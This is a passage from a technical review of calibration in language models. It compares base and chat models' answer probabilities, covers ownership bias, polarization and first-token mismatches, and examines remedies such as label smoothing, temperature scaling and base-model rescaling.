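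All six models were more confident in an answer when it was presented as their own, which Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call "ownership bias". On MMLU, the average difference in confidence was 0.158 for P(True), 0.181 for percentages and 0.268 for phrases. For P(True), it ranged from 0.070 in Qwen3 30B to 0.312 in Gemma 3 4B. This bias is somewhat surprising because chat models tend to agree with users, which would have the opposite effect.

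The same pattern appeared on GSM8K (maths word problems), on TruthfulQA, and on MMLU questions without the list of options. Removing the options roughly halved the difference in P(True), to 0.075. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 also showed the pattern on MMLU with the options included, with a difference of 0.076 for P(True) and 0.222 for phrases, so the effect is not limited to open models.

Putting the answer in the user's turn is an easy way to reduce overconfidence. It lowered the chat models' average ECE of P(True) from 0.288 to 0.190, still about twice the base models' 0.096. For Llama 3.1 70B, the ECE fell to 0.022, slightly below the base model's.

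There are two reasons to be careful with this result. First, the prompts for stated confidence also differ in form. The assistant version asks about "your answer" in a new turn, while the user version asks about "the answer" in the same message, so some of the effect could come from the wording or the extra turn. Second, three quarters of the answers in the MMLU test were wrong, so almost anything that makes a model less confident will improve its calibration there. In ordinary use, a model judges the answer it chose. These models chose correctly 58–83% of the time on letters, so a general drop in confidence would help less. Some of the improvement does seem more selective than a general drop. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found a group of wrong answers that the models gave close to zero confidence when the user proposed them, and up to 60% when the assistant did.

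### Probability piling onto one letter

Müller and colleagues examined how probabilities are distributed, which ECE does not show, in base, chat and reasoning models from five providers. Reasoning models are chat models trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. The tests were MMLU, GPQA (graduate-level science questions), a multiple-choice version of GSM8K, and a harder set of ARC science questions. Each prompt contained three solved examples, and confidence was the renormalised probability of the chosen letter.

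Many of the chat models put nearly all the probability on a single letter for almost every question. Müller and colleagues call this polarization and distinguish it from ordinary overconfidence, in which confidence can still help rank a model's answers by how likely they are to be correct. ECE was also higher on the maths and GPQA questions than on MMLU, as expected if confidence stays near the maximum while accuracy falls.

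Polarization is common after chat training but not inevitable, since the probabilities of Mistral's chat models did not collapse in this way.

The base models may have been at a disadvantage in this comparison. Müller and colleagues tried four prompts and kept the one that gave the answer letters the most probability on average across all types of model. With that prompt, the letters received 99% of the probability in chat models but only 24% in base models. A plainer prompt without instructions would have given them 36% in chat models and 59% in base models. Renormalising corrects for the missing probability, but it doesn't help a model interpret the task. Base Gemma 3 27B was left out of the comparison because none of the letters was among its 20 most likely next tokens. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, using a different prompt, measured 73% accuracy for the same model.

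Chat models can also concentrate probability on tokens that aren't answers. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) examined the first token of Gemma 4 31B's written solutions to GSM8K problems. The chat version gave its most likely first token a probability of 0.995, but it solved almost as many problems when the researchers forced it to start with one of its other top 20 tokens. The base model spread its probability more widely, and its accuracy fell from 70% with its most likely first token to 55% with the twentieth. This fits the idea that chat training sharpens next-token probabilities in general, even when the choice of token barely affects accuracy. If so, a probability of 0.99 on an answer letter may reflect the same sharpening and be a poor guide to the evidence for that answer.

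### Reasoning models

Müller and colleagues measured the probabilities that reasoning models gave to each answer letter after finishing their chain of thought. OpenAI's gpt-oss models and Mistral's Magistral tended to settle on an option early in their reasoning, and their probabilities then became concentrated on one letter. Qwen3 and two DeepSeek-R1 models reasoned for longer and compared several options. Their probabilities stayed spread out, and their calibration was about as good as that of base models or better.

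The difference varies more with the provider than with the model's size or architecture, and Müller and colleagues suspect that training methods explain it. They acknowledge that this is a guess, because the providers do not disclose those methods. Magistral is also weak evidence because it often failed to stop reasoning. The researchers cut it off at 4,096 tokens and added a sentence telling it to give a single letter. It might have given a less confident answer if it had finished reasoning on its own.

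A letter probability also means something different after a chain of thought. The model's overall probability for an answer averages over all the reasoning it might have written:

P(B | question) = Σ_r P(r | question) × P(B | question, r)

Here r is one possible chain of thought. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia, 70% of its chains end at Canberra and the rest at Sydney, and it always gives the answer its chain reached. Its overall probability for Canberra is then 0.70, but a researcher who reads the probabilities of the answer letters after one chain will see a probability of 1 for whichever city that chain reached. The collapse in gpt-oss therefore doesn't show that the model's overall probabilities are close to 0 or 1, because measuring those requires sampling many chains per question.

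### Whether the probabilities still predict correct answers

Müller and colleagues argue that temperature scaling cannot repair a polarized distribution because the remaining differences between scores are mostly noise. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2025) are more optimistic in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*. They found that the 15 chat models they tested were consistently miscalibrated, but in the models that did well on the questions, right answers tended to have higher probabilities than wrong ones.

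The October 2024 version of the paper by Plaut and colleagues gives detailed results for 14 models, from Falcon 7B to GPT-4 Turbo. They used five multiple-choice tests and two phrasings of the prompt, without solved examples. They let each model write its reply, found the answer letter in it, and recorded that letter's probability. Most models were clearly overconfident. AUROC, where 50% is chance, averaged 86% for GPT-4 Turbo, 82% for Llama 3 70B, 71% for Llama 3 8B, and 52% for Falcon 7B, which answered few questions correctly.

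The two findings are compatible, because AUROC depends only on the order of the probabilities. A model that gives 0.9999 to its right answers and 0.99 to its wrong ones looks collapsed on a calibration plot but has a perfect AUROC. That order is lost only when the probabilities become equal, or so close that noise determines which is higher. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) found such ties in GPT-4o, which returned a confidence of exactly 1.0 on 22.7% of MMLU questions, and in GPT-4o Mini, which did so on 45.7%. Even so, fitting a correction to GPT-4o's scores lowered its ECE on MMLU to 0.048.

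Plaut and colleagues also showed that the surviving information is useful in practice. They let models decline to answer, giving one point for a right answer and deducting one or two points for a wrong one. They used just 20 labelled questions to choose a confidence threshold below which the model would abstain, and this substantially improved scores.

More accurate models tended to have higher AUROCs (r = 0.83), but accuracy had no significant correlation with calibration error (r = −0.21). Plaut and colleagues expect better models to get better at separating right from wrong answers without becoming better calibrated. The first prediction has decent support, though Mixtral 8x7B answered 69% of questions correctly and had an AUROC of only 62%. The second has weaker support because, with 14 models, a correlation of −0.21 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.67 to 0.36. Calibration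 could still improve fairly strongly with accuracy.

They conclude that chat training distorts the information about uncertainty in a model's probabilities but does not erase it all. They tested no base models, however, so they cannot tell how much was lost. Llama 3 8B's AUROC of 71% might be as good as its base model's or considerably worse.

### When the first token and the written reply disagree

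These comparisons assume that the letter probabilities reflect the answer the chat model would give. This was often false in older models. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024, *My Answer is C*) asked six chat models MMLU questions and told them to reply with a single letter. They recorded which letter had the highest probability as the first token, then let each model write its reply and used a trained classifier to identify the option it chose.

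The first-token answer and the written reply disagreed on 51% of questions for Llama 2 7B, 35% for Llama 2 13B and 13% for Llama 2 70B. They disagreed on between 9% and 15% for the three Mistral models. Accuracy was usually lower when measured by first token. Llama 2 7B got 41% of questions right in its written replies and 35% by first token. It refused every question in the MMLU subject "moral scenarios", but its first-token probabilities still ranked the letters and so counted as answers.

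*Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) describes two ways this can happen. The model may be about to write something other than a letter, such as "Sure", so the ranking of the letters reflects a reply it was unlikely to give. Or it may be about to write "A" as an article, as in "A possible answer could be C", which makes the probability of "A" high even though the model isn't choosing option A.

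A researcher measuring calibration can therefore pair a confidence with an answer the model did not give in its reply. If Llama 2 7B's first-token probabilities favour Sydney as Australia's capital but its reply is Canberra, a high probability for Sydney looks like overconfidence, even though no user would see that answer. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that written answers also changed less than first-token answers when researchers altered the questions, except in a Mistral model whose first tokens matched its replies.

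The more recent comparisons mostly avoid the problem. Plaut and colleagues took the probability from the letter in the written reply, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues began the assistant's turn with "Answer:", which leaves little room for a preamble. In Müller and colleagues' chat models, the answer letters received 99% of the probability under the chosen prompt but only 36% under the prompt without instructions. Newer models can therefore still give misleading first tokens if the prompt does not make the format clear.

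### What released pairs cannot show about cause

In the comparisons using lettered options, released chat models are usually worse calibrated than their base models. It is unclear from these comparisons which part of the training is responsible, because a chat model has typically gone through supervised examples, preference training and reinforcement learning, each with its own data, and the developer usually releases only the end result. The base and chat models also don't always come from the same version. Müller and colleagues had to compare base Llama 3.1 70B with the chat version of Llama 3.3, and base Mistral Small 3.1 with the chat version of 3.2.

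Running the chat model without its template only partly separates the effect of training from the effect of format. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did not run the base models inside the template, so the 0.027 that it added to the average ECE is its effect only on models already trained to use it. A chat model without its template also receives unfamiliar input, which could cause some of the calibration damage that appears in that condition.

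Mistral's chat models and the Qwen3 reasoning model show that further training can leave the letter probabilities fairly intact, but not which part of the training kept them that way. Finding out requires starting from one base model and changing one part of the training at a time. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) does this with Llama 3.1 8B, comparing versions made with supervised examples, preference training and reinforcement learning. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) tests whether further fine-tuning can restore a model's calibration after preference training.

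## Fine-tuning and rescaling experiments on option probabilities

### Training on the bracket or the letter

He et al. tried to find out which part of chat training damages option probabilities. They began by testing successive versions of two 7-billion-parameter Llama models on MMLU. Confidence rose with every stage of training, whether or not accuracy did.

The researchers then fine-tuned three copies of a base model, Llama 1 13B, to decide whether two questions from Quora were duplicates. The model replied with "(A)" or "(B)". The opening bracket only signals that the model is about to pick an option, while the letter gives its answer. One copy learned only from its errors on the bracket, another only from its errors on the letter, and the third from both.

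On MMLU questions without solved examples, the copy trained only on the bracket had about the same accuracy, confidence and ECE as the base model with five solved examples. The other two copies were overconfident. Like solved examples, bracket training had taught the model to reply with an option, and it left the model's preferences among the options mostly unchanged. The effects of training on the two tokens were not fully separate, since training on either one also changed the probability of the other.

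He et al. attribute the overconfidence to each training example having exactly one right letter. Training therefore pushes that letter's probability towards 1, and the effect carries over to other questions. This can't be the whole explanation, because pre-training also shows the model only one continuation of each text, yet it produces well-calibrated models. A model that can't memorise its examples gets the lowest average loss by matching its probabilities to how often each answer is right.

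Two differences between fine-tuning and pre-training could explain why fine-tuning harmed calibration. A small dataset is easier to memorise, especially over several passes, and a model that has memorised its examples can be certain of every one. The training task may also be easier than the test. If a model learns to spot duplicates with 90% accuracy, large gaps between its letter scores are appropriate for that task. If it then answers only half the MMLU questions correctly, similar gaps will make it overconfident.

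*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* gives some support to the second idea. It also trains models on answers to multiple-choice questions, but uses questions from the relevant field and starts from chat models that are already overconfident. Training reduced their ECE from between 0.14 and 0.20 to between 0.02 and 0.07. Some versions of the method also pull the confidence in each bin towards that bin's accuracy, so the choice of questions may not explain all of the improvement. The results still show that training on letters doesn't have to cause overconfidence.

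The paper also argues that a model cannot be perfectly calibrated once its accuracy passes some level. This can only be a limit on what training achieves in practice, because the ECE is always zero if the confidence in every top answer is set to the model's average accuracy.

Bracket-only training is hard to use in practice because a chat model has to learn to write explanations and refusals as well as option letters. He et al. say it is unclear how to separate format from answer in open-ended replies, and they present the three schemes only as a proof of concept.

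### Instruction data and partial fine-tuning

Zhu and colleagues instruction-tuned the base model LLaMA 7B with different data and methods. They used two datasets, Alpaca and OpenAssistant. An OpenAI model generated Alpaca's instructions and replies from 175 human-written tasks, while volunteers wrote OpenAssistant. They took samples of equal size from both and trained for three passes over the data.

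Fine-tuning on Alpaca harmed calibration most when it updated all the model's weights. After one pass through OpenAssistant, the model was better calibrated on MMLU than the base model, but its calibration quickly worsened in later passes. Longer pre-training, by contrast, had generally improved calibration. This fits the idea that repeatedly fitting a small dataset causes the harm.

Calibration worsened less with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones. Extra passes with LoRA often changed the ECE by only about 0.001. But He et al. also used LoRA, and their models still became overconfident when trained on letters.

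Zhu et al. suspect that fine-tuning on Alpaca harms calibration more than fine-tuning on OpenAssistant because Alpaca's examples are less varied. They found that Alpaca's replies cluster more tightly in meaning, but they describe the explanation as mostly intuition, and the two datasets also differ in other ways.

### Label smoothing

If training pushes probabilities too close to 1, an obvious remedy is to change the target. Label smoothing asks the model to put a probability of slightly less than 1 on the correct token and to spread the rest evenly over the vocabulary:

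target for token k = (1 − β) × [1 if k is the correct token, otherwise 0] + β / K

Here K is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and β is the amount of smoothing. In *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025) fine-tuned three base models on three instruction datasets, with β = 0 and β = 0.1. The table shows ECE on MMLU with five solved examples, first without smoothing and then with it.

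| Training data | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.134 → 0.094 | 0.113 → 0.073 | 0.343 → 0.125 |
| Tulu 3 mixture | 0.096 → 0.028 | 0.050 → 0.012 | 0.341 → 0.020 |
| OpenHermes | 0.071 → 0.014 | 0.038 → 0.016 | 0.353 → 0.016 |

Smoothing lowered the ECE in all nine cases and changed accuracy by about one percentage point at most. Alpaca was again the most harmful dataset for Mistral and Llama, though the choice of data made almost no difference for Gemma.

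It is a little surprising that smoothing helps with letters. Gemma 2 has about 256,000 tokens, so with β = 0.1 each wrong letter has a target of only 0.0000004, which doesn't teach the model to put a sensible share of probability on the other options. A better explanation seems to be that smoothing reduces the gaps between scores. Huang et al. show that it acts approximately as a penalty on the gaps between the highest score and all the others in the vocabulary, which could also shrink the gaps between letters. Capping confidence at 0.9 can't fully explain the improvement. After smoothed training on the Tulu 3 mixture, Gemma got 53% of questions right with an ECE of 0.020, so its average confidence was at most 0.55, well below that cap.

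Smoothing helped the Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters much less than the one with 8 billion. Huang et al. prove that models with a large vocabulary and small internal vectors can only concentrate their probabilities up to a limit, and argue that such models have less overconfidence to remove. Gemma 2 2B does not fit this argument well, since it has the largest vocabulary and was by far the most overconfident. Huang et al. attribute its overconfidence partly to a feature of Gemma 2 that caps its scores, but such a cap would normally make extreme probabilities harder to reach.

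### Rewards and preferences

Instruction tuning alone can therefore cause overconfidence. Preference training could add to it in a different way. In the standard form of RLHF, a reward model scores replies, and the language model learns to get high scores without moving too far from where it started. He et al. use a known result for the ideal outcome of this training:

p(y | x) ∝ p_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

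Here p_ref is the model before this stage, r is the reward, and β (unrelated to the β in label smoothing) sets how strongly training penalises departures from p_ref. If p_ref gives Canberra 0.70 and Sydney 0.30, the reward for Canberra is higher by 1, and β is 0.5, then the odds on Canberra rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4, and its probability rises to 0.95.

Whether this damage is reversible depends on the rewards. If they were proportional to the logarithm of the model's original probabilities, so that r = c × log p_ref, fine-tuning would multiply every gap between scores by the same factor, 1 + c/β. Dividing the scores by that factor would restore the original probabilities exactly. But if the rewards depend on something unrelated to those probabilities, dividing the scores by a single number cannot undo their effect.

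*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* attributes the poor calibration of aligned models to "preference collapse". If 60% of people prefer one reply to another, a model that matched their preferences would favour it 60:40, but preference training tends to push the ratio well beyond that. The paper argues that the same tendency carries over to lettered multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one option whether or not it is correct.

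Reward models can also favour confident language directly. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) took replies that people had preferred and made two copies of each, one with a high confidence score (7 to 10 out of 10) and one with a low score (0 to 3). One reward model scored the high-confidence copy higher 2,884 times and the low-confidence copy higher 89 times. With replies that people had rejected, the high-confidence copy still scored higher more often, by 2,598 to 374.

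To test the effect of biased rewards, they retrained a reward model to favour high confidence on good replies and low confidence on bad ones. When they used it to train Llama 3 8B, the ECE of stated confidence on GSM8K was 6.4 percentage points lower than with ordinary RLHF, and accuracy was 2.7 points higher. This is good evidence that biased rewards contribute to overconfident statements. It is much weaker evidence about option probabilities, because a one-letter reply contains no confidence statement for a reward model to favour.

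The evidence on how much preference training further harms calibration is mixed. Zhu et al. applied RLHF to their Alpaca-trained model and found no significant further rise in ECE. But the model was already badly calibrated, and they used LoRA, which had limited the damage in their other experiments. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured three successive versions of Llama 3.1 8B on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions. ECE rose substantially, from 0.149 after supervised training to 0.251 after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected replies without a separate reward model. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers then did almost no further harm, leaving ECE at 0.252.

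### Rescaling with a temperature

Temperature scaling tests whether the damage is mainly a matter of scale. With every score divided by T, the probabilities become:

p_i = exp(s_i / T) / Σ_j exp(s_j / T)

Suppose a chat model gives the four options scores of 5, 2, 1 and 0.

| Option | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 5 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| Sydney | 2 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
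| Melbourne | 1 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Perth | 0 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

Canberra stays the top option at any T, so rescaling never changes accuracy. When questions have more than two options, though, rescaling can change which of two questions the model seems surer about. At T = 2.5, a top probability of 0.88 falls to 0.69 if nearly all the rest is on one other option, while a top probability of 0.95 falls to 0.63 if the rest is split equally among three.

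Kadavath and colleagues largely corrected the calibration of their RLHF models with a single temperature, T = 2.5. We would expect this if RLHF had simply multiplied all of a base model's scores by 2.5.

He et al. tried the same temperature, T = 2.5, on Llama 2 Chat 70B and found that the best temperature can differ greatly between tasks. Averaged over the 57 MMLU subjects, T = 2.5 lowered the ECE from 0.174 to 0.112, but it raised the ECE in 15 of them. In professional law, where the model was very overconfident, the ECE fell from 0.313 to 0.077. In jurisprudence it rose from 0.072 to 0.235, because the model's confidence had been about right and lowering it made the model underconfident. Multiplying well-calibrated scores by a single constant would not produce this pattern.

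Fitting a separate temperature to each subject should help, but it normally requires questions with known answers. With only five such questions per subject, the average ECE was 0.150, worse than using a temperature of 2.5 for every subject. A model that is right 70% of the time will get all five questions right about one time in six, and fitting the temperature to those five would then raise its confidence.

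### The base model as a reference

He et al. therefore fitted T to the base model's probabilities instead of the known answers. They chose the T that brought the chat model's option probabilities closest to the base model's, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which quantifies how much one distribution differs from another. In the example above, if the base model's probabilities were the ones in the last column, this method would find T = 2.5 from a single question. With five questions per subject, as before, the average ECE over the MMLU subjects fell to 0.096. That may be close to the lowest ECE one can measure, since many subjects have only a hundred or so questions and small samples inflate ECE.

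The method works poorly when the two models choose different answers. Suppose the base model prefers Sydney, with probabilities of 0.10 for Canberra, 0.60 for Sydney and 0.15 for each of the others, while the chat model still has the scores 5, 2, 1 and 0. No temperature can put Sydney first. The closest match is an infinite T, which gives every option 25%. Questions like this raise the fitted temperature and make the chat model underconfident on every question.

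Luo and colleagues fix this by using only questions on which both models choose the same letter. Their method doesn't need the correct answers, so it can use any number of questions. On Gemma 3 12B, it lowered the average ECE over MMLU subjects from 0.237 to 0.086, compared with 0.097 for a temperature fitted to the few labelled questions available for each subject.

However, the questions on which the models agree are probably easier than the rest, so a temperature fitted to them may be too low for the others. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* also tries to use the questions on which they disagree. It estimates both models' option probabilities at each layer by applying the final output step to that layer's result. When Llama 3.1 8B and its chat version agreed, their probabilities stayed close through the layers, and the chat version mostly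 just ended up more confident. When they disagreed, their probabilities diverged sharply at one of the middle layers.

The paper's method, Dual-Align, compares final probabilities when the two models' calculations stay close. When the calculations diverge, it gives more weight to comparing how evenly the chosen letter's score is spread over the later layers. It still produces a single temperature. The table gives ECE on MMLU.

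| Chat model | No rescaling | Agreed questions only | Dual-Align | T fitted to known answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.108 | 0.078 | 0.029 | 0.015 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.167 | 0.051 | 0.024 | 0.023 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.238 | 0.168 | 0.052 | 0.052 |

Matching final probabilities on all questions barely improved the calibration of Llama 3.1 8B, leaving an ECE of 0.103, so disagreements are a problem for the simpler approach. It is less clear why spreading over layers should be a good guide to calibration. The paper's mathematical argument only bounds the error up to an unknown constant, so the support for the method comes from results like these.

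A base model other than the chat model's own can also serve as the reference. Luo et al. used Google's base Gemma 3 12B to rescale OpenAI's GPT-4o on MedMCQA, and the ECE fell from 0.212 to 0.070. The method seems to have worked because base Gemma's confidence was a reasonable guide to how confident a model should be on these questions overall, and choosing one temperature requires little more than that. It can't have recovered the confidence of GPT-4o's own base model on each question.

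### How much information is left

A low ECE after rescaling doesn't prove that the probabilities still contain useful information. Suppose a chat model gives its chosen option a score of 8 and the other three a score of 0 on every question, and is right 70% of the time. Its confidence is always 0.999 and its ECE is 0.30. Temperature scaling with T = 4.1 lowers its confidence to 0.70 on every question and its ECE to essentially zero, but its confidence still doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Kadavath and colleagues' result therefore doesn't rule out this kind of collapse.

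The Brier score is a better test, because a model with accuracy a can score below a(1 − a) only if its confidences help separate right from wrong answers. GPT-4o passes this test on MedMCQA, with a score of 0.148 after rescaling with base Gemma. If it was overconfident throughout before rescaling, its original ECE of 0.212 implies an accuracy of at most 79%, so a constant confidence would score at least 0.167.

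DPO raised the Brier score of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.237 to 0.282, but after rescaling, the supervised version scored 0.213 and the two later versions both scored 0.212. If the three versions were similarly accurate, DPO exaggerated the probabilities but destroyed little of the information that remained after supervised training. The comparison doesn't show how much information supervised training had already destroyed.

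Luo et al. also had models answer only when their confidence was above a threshold, and accuracy at every threshold was higher after rescaling. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because rescaling lowers confidence, so fewer answers pass the same threshold, and those that do tend to be the ones the model was most confident in. A user could get much the same benefit by raising the threshold instead.

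Even when rescaling reveals useful information, the temperature applies to a choice among a few letters. A written answer requires a choice among the whole vocabulary at every token, where the same temperature can have a very different effect. In the lettered question, T = 2.5 lowers the probability of Canberra from 0.93 to 0.61. In an extreme case where one token has a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1 is spread evenly over 100,000 alternatives, it would lower that token's probability to about 0.002. Rescaling also can't combine the probabilities of different wordings of the same answer.

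Luo et al. and the Dual-Align paper avoid this difficulty by having the chat model write an answer and then rescaling its P(True) for that answer. On TruthfulQA, Luo et al. lowered the ECE of Qwen2.5 32B's chat version from 0.310 to 0.052. This improves the calibration of P(True) but leaves the probabilities of the written answers themselves unchanged. Using a base model to score those answers directly requires a different method.

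## Short written answers scored by their token probabilities

When a model writes an answer in its own words, researchers have to combine the probabilities of several tokens into one confidence score. Several methods are common, and the choice of method can make the same model look underconfident or overconfident.

### Four scores for one answer

Suppose a model answers "Who composed the Brandenburg Concertos?" with "Johann Sebastian Bach", and each name is one token. It gives "Johann" a probability of 0.30, then "Sebastian" 0.95, then "Bach" 0.99.

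| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Product | 0.30 × 0.95 × 0.99 | 0.28 |
| Geometric mean | cube root of the product | 0.66 |
| Arithmetic mean | (0.30 + 0.95 + 0.99) / 3 | 0.75 |

If the model gets 70% of such questions right, the arithmetic mean is slightly too high, the geometric mean is slightly too low, and the other two scores are far too low.

The means are higher than the product because they include tokens that complete a name the model has already started. Also counting a full stop with a probability of 0.99 raises the arithmetic mean to 0.81, although a full stop is no evidence about the composer.

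An unlikely token lowers the geometric mean more than the arithmetic mean. If "Johann" had a probability of only 0.01, the geometric mean would fall to 0.21, but the arithmetic mean would still be 0.65. An answer made mostly of predictable tokens can therefore have a fairly high arithmetic mean even if its first word was very unlikely.

Holtzman and colleagues suggest that averaging can still be useful because tokens tend to be about equally common. The number of tokens in an answer therefore roughly indicates how rare its wording is, and averaging may partly correct for that rarity. But when the largest GPT-3 chose between options by the probability of their full text, averaging lowered its accuracy on the easier part of ARC from 73.5% to 67.0%, though it raised its accuracy on HellaSwag from 57.6% to 77.2%.

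### Competition between wordings

None of the four scores shows whether the remaining 0.70 of the first-token probability went to other wordings of the same name, such as "Bach" and "J. S. Bach", or to other composers.

Holtzman and colleagues, who named this competition between wordings, give the example of a question about what a human who wants to submerge himself in water should use. The right option is "whirlpool bath", but a model is more likely to write "bathtub", which is not on the list. They correct for this by dividing each option's probability by its probability after a generic lead-in such as "the answer is:", so that options with rare wordings are not at a disadvantage. The resulting ratio works for ranking options, but it is not a confidence because it can exceed 1.

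Holtzman and colleagues also tried to show that competition between wordings caused the trouble. In COPA, a test of cause and effect, a model might have to choose whether a bar closed because it was crowded or because it was 3 AM. They reversed the order, giving the model each reason first and measuring the probability of "the bar closed" after it. Both options are then scored on the same string, so wordings cannot compete.

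They concluded that competition was the main reason plain probabilities did worse than their ratio, but their results support this only weakly. Averaged over the eight models, accuracy was 71.9% with plain probabilities, 72.7% with the reversed questions and 74.8% with the ratio. The reversed questions, which removed the competition, therefore produced only about a quarter of the ratio's gain. However, they were probably less natural, which may have lowered accuracy somewhat.

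Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out how much damage competition can do when there is a list of options. Let M be the total probability of the listed strings. Other wordings can hold at most 1 − M, so competition cannot have changed the model's choice if

1 − M < P(top option) − P(second option).

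If a model puts 0.55 on "whirlpool bath" and 0.35 on "puddle", only 0.10 is left for all other strings. Even if all of that belonged to synonyms of "puddle", the model's choice would still be "whirlpool bath". When Wiegreffe and colleagues showed instruction-tuned models the options and two solved examples, competition from synonyms could have affected at most 5% of the answers. But showing the options substantially lowered the accuracy of some base models, so a model can put more probability on the listed strings and still choose among them less accurately.

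The bound doesn't help when the question has no answer options. The researcher has only the string the model wrote, so M is that string's probability, and the probability the model gives to Bach being the composer could be anywhere between 0.28 and 1.

Sometimes a researcher can supply a list of possible answers afterwards. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) studies models that answer questions about another model's internal state, in this case which of 20 secret words it was hiding. When the oracles wrote freely, almost all their wrong answers were words outside the list, such as "secret", "password" or "yes". Scoring only the 20 candidates raised every oracle's accuracy and gave well-calibrated confidences without rescaling. Adding up the probabilities of synonyms would not have been enough, because the competing answers were generic words rather than synonyms of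 the right answer.

A question can also have several different correct answers. If it asks for a moon of Jupiter, a model that can name several will divide its probability among them. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* points out that this lowers the model's confidence in each answer, even though all of them are correct.

### Early results on chat models

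In *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared the calibration of Google's base model PaLM with that of Flan-PaLM, its instruction-tuned version. They used the product of an answer's token probabilities as the model's confidence. The questions came from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, which they split into clear questions and ambiguous ones (AmbigQA).

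| PaLM → Flan-PaLM | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear questions | 51.7% → 65.8% | 0.843 → 0.833 | 0.141 → 0.098 |
| Ambiguous questions | 44.8% → 57.6% | 0.731 → 0.698 | 0.316 → 0.356 |

Cole and colleagues write that instruction tuning greatly improved accuracy but worsened both ranking and calibration. In their figures, ECE is higher only on the ambiguous questions. On those questions, the models sometimes wrote out an interpretation before answering, and the extra tokens would have lowered the product of the token probabilities. If this had already made the scores too low, higher accuracy alone would have increased the error. The result is therefore weak evidence that instruction tuning made the model overconfident in its written answers.

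In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) looked for a confidence measure that would work for chat models whose developers did not release token probabilities. They compared stated confidence with the share of ten sampled answers that agreed with the most common one, using another language model to decide which answers were equivalent. They call this share the model's conditional probability, but it estimates confidence in an answer's meaning, so the existence of several wordings for the same answer should not have affected it much.

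Stated confidence was usually better calibrated than sampled confidence. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-4's ECE was 0.078 with sampling and 0.024 with a stated probability. On SciQ, a set of science exam questions, stating a probability lowered its ECE only from 0.219 to 0.201, but asking for four guesses with a probability for each lowered it to 0.056. Claude 1 did worse with stated confidence on SciQ, with an ECE of 0.265 compared with 0.216 for sampling.

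The method with the lower ECE did not always give more informative confidence scores. On TriviaQA, Llama 2 70B Chat had a lower ECE with stated confidence (0.071) than with sampling (0.151), but after temperature scaling its Brier score was better with sampling (0.156) than with stated confidence (0.186). Tian and colleagues also compared this model with its base version and found that RLHF generally worsened the calibration of the model's probabilities.

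### Base models as scorers

Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, use a base model to score answers that its chat version wrote. The chat model answers a question after five solved examples. The base model then reads the same prompt and answer, and the confidence is the arithmetic mean of the probabilities it gives to the answer's tokens:

confidence = (1/n) × Σ P_base(token t | prompt, earlier tokens)

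Replacing the chat model's probabilities with the base model's requires no known answers. The table shows how this changed the expected calibration error (ECE). A language model graded the written answers, and it disagreed with human graders on only 1 of the 100 that the researchers checked.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Olmo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (letters) | 0.107 → 0.038 | 0.257 → 0.039 | 0.247 → 0.047 |
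| TriviaQA | 0.173 → 0.031 | 0.341 → 0.112 | 0.212 → 0.027 |
| WebQuestions | 0.383 → 0.187 | 0.449 → 0.198 | 0.364 → 0.159 |
| Natural Questions | 0.453 → 0.246 | 0.556 → 0.316 | 0.440 → 0.230 |
| SQuAD | 0.526 → 0.296 | 0.601 → 0.322 | 0.446 → 0.213 |

The base model's scores were better calibrated than the chat model's in all fifteen cases, so its advantage holds for written answers as well as lettered ones. But its calibration was not always as good on written answers. The base Llama model's ECE was about as low on TriviaQA as on lettered MMLU questions, but eight times as high on Natural Questions, even though both sets of written answers used the same prompt, scoring rule and grader. The dataset therefore mattered more than the format in this comparison.

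SQuAD was probably the hardest test. People wrote its questions about particular passages, but the prompt did not include them, so some questions may not make sense on their own.

The Llama results suggest why the base model was well calibrated on TriviaQA. If a model's scores are too high at every level of confidence, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. Assuming this holds for both models on the three harder tests, the base model's average confidence was lower than the chat model's by 0.20 on WebQuestions, 0.21 on Natural Questions and 0.23 on SQuAD. On TriviaQA the difference was between 0.14 and 0.20. Switching to the base model therefore lowered confidence by a similar amount on all four tests, which was about the reduction needed on TriviaQA but less than half of what was needed on Natural Questions and SQuAD.

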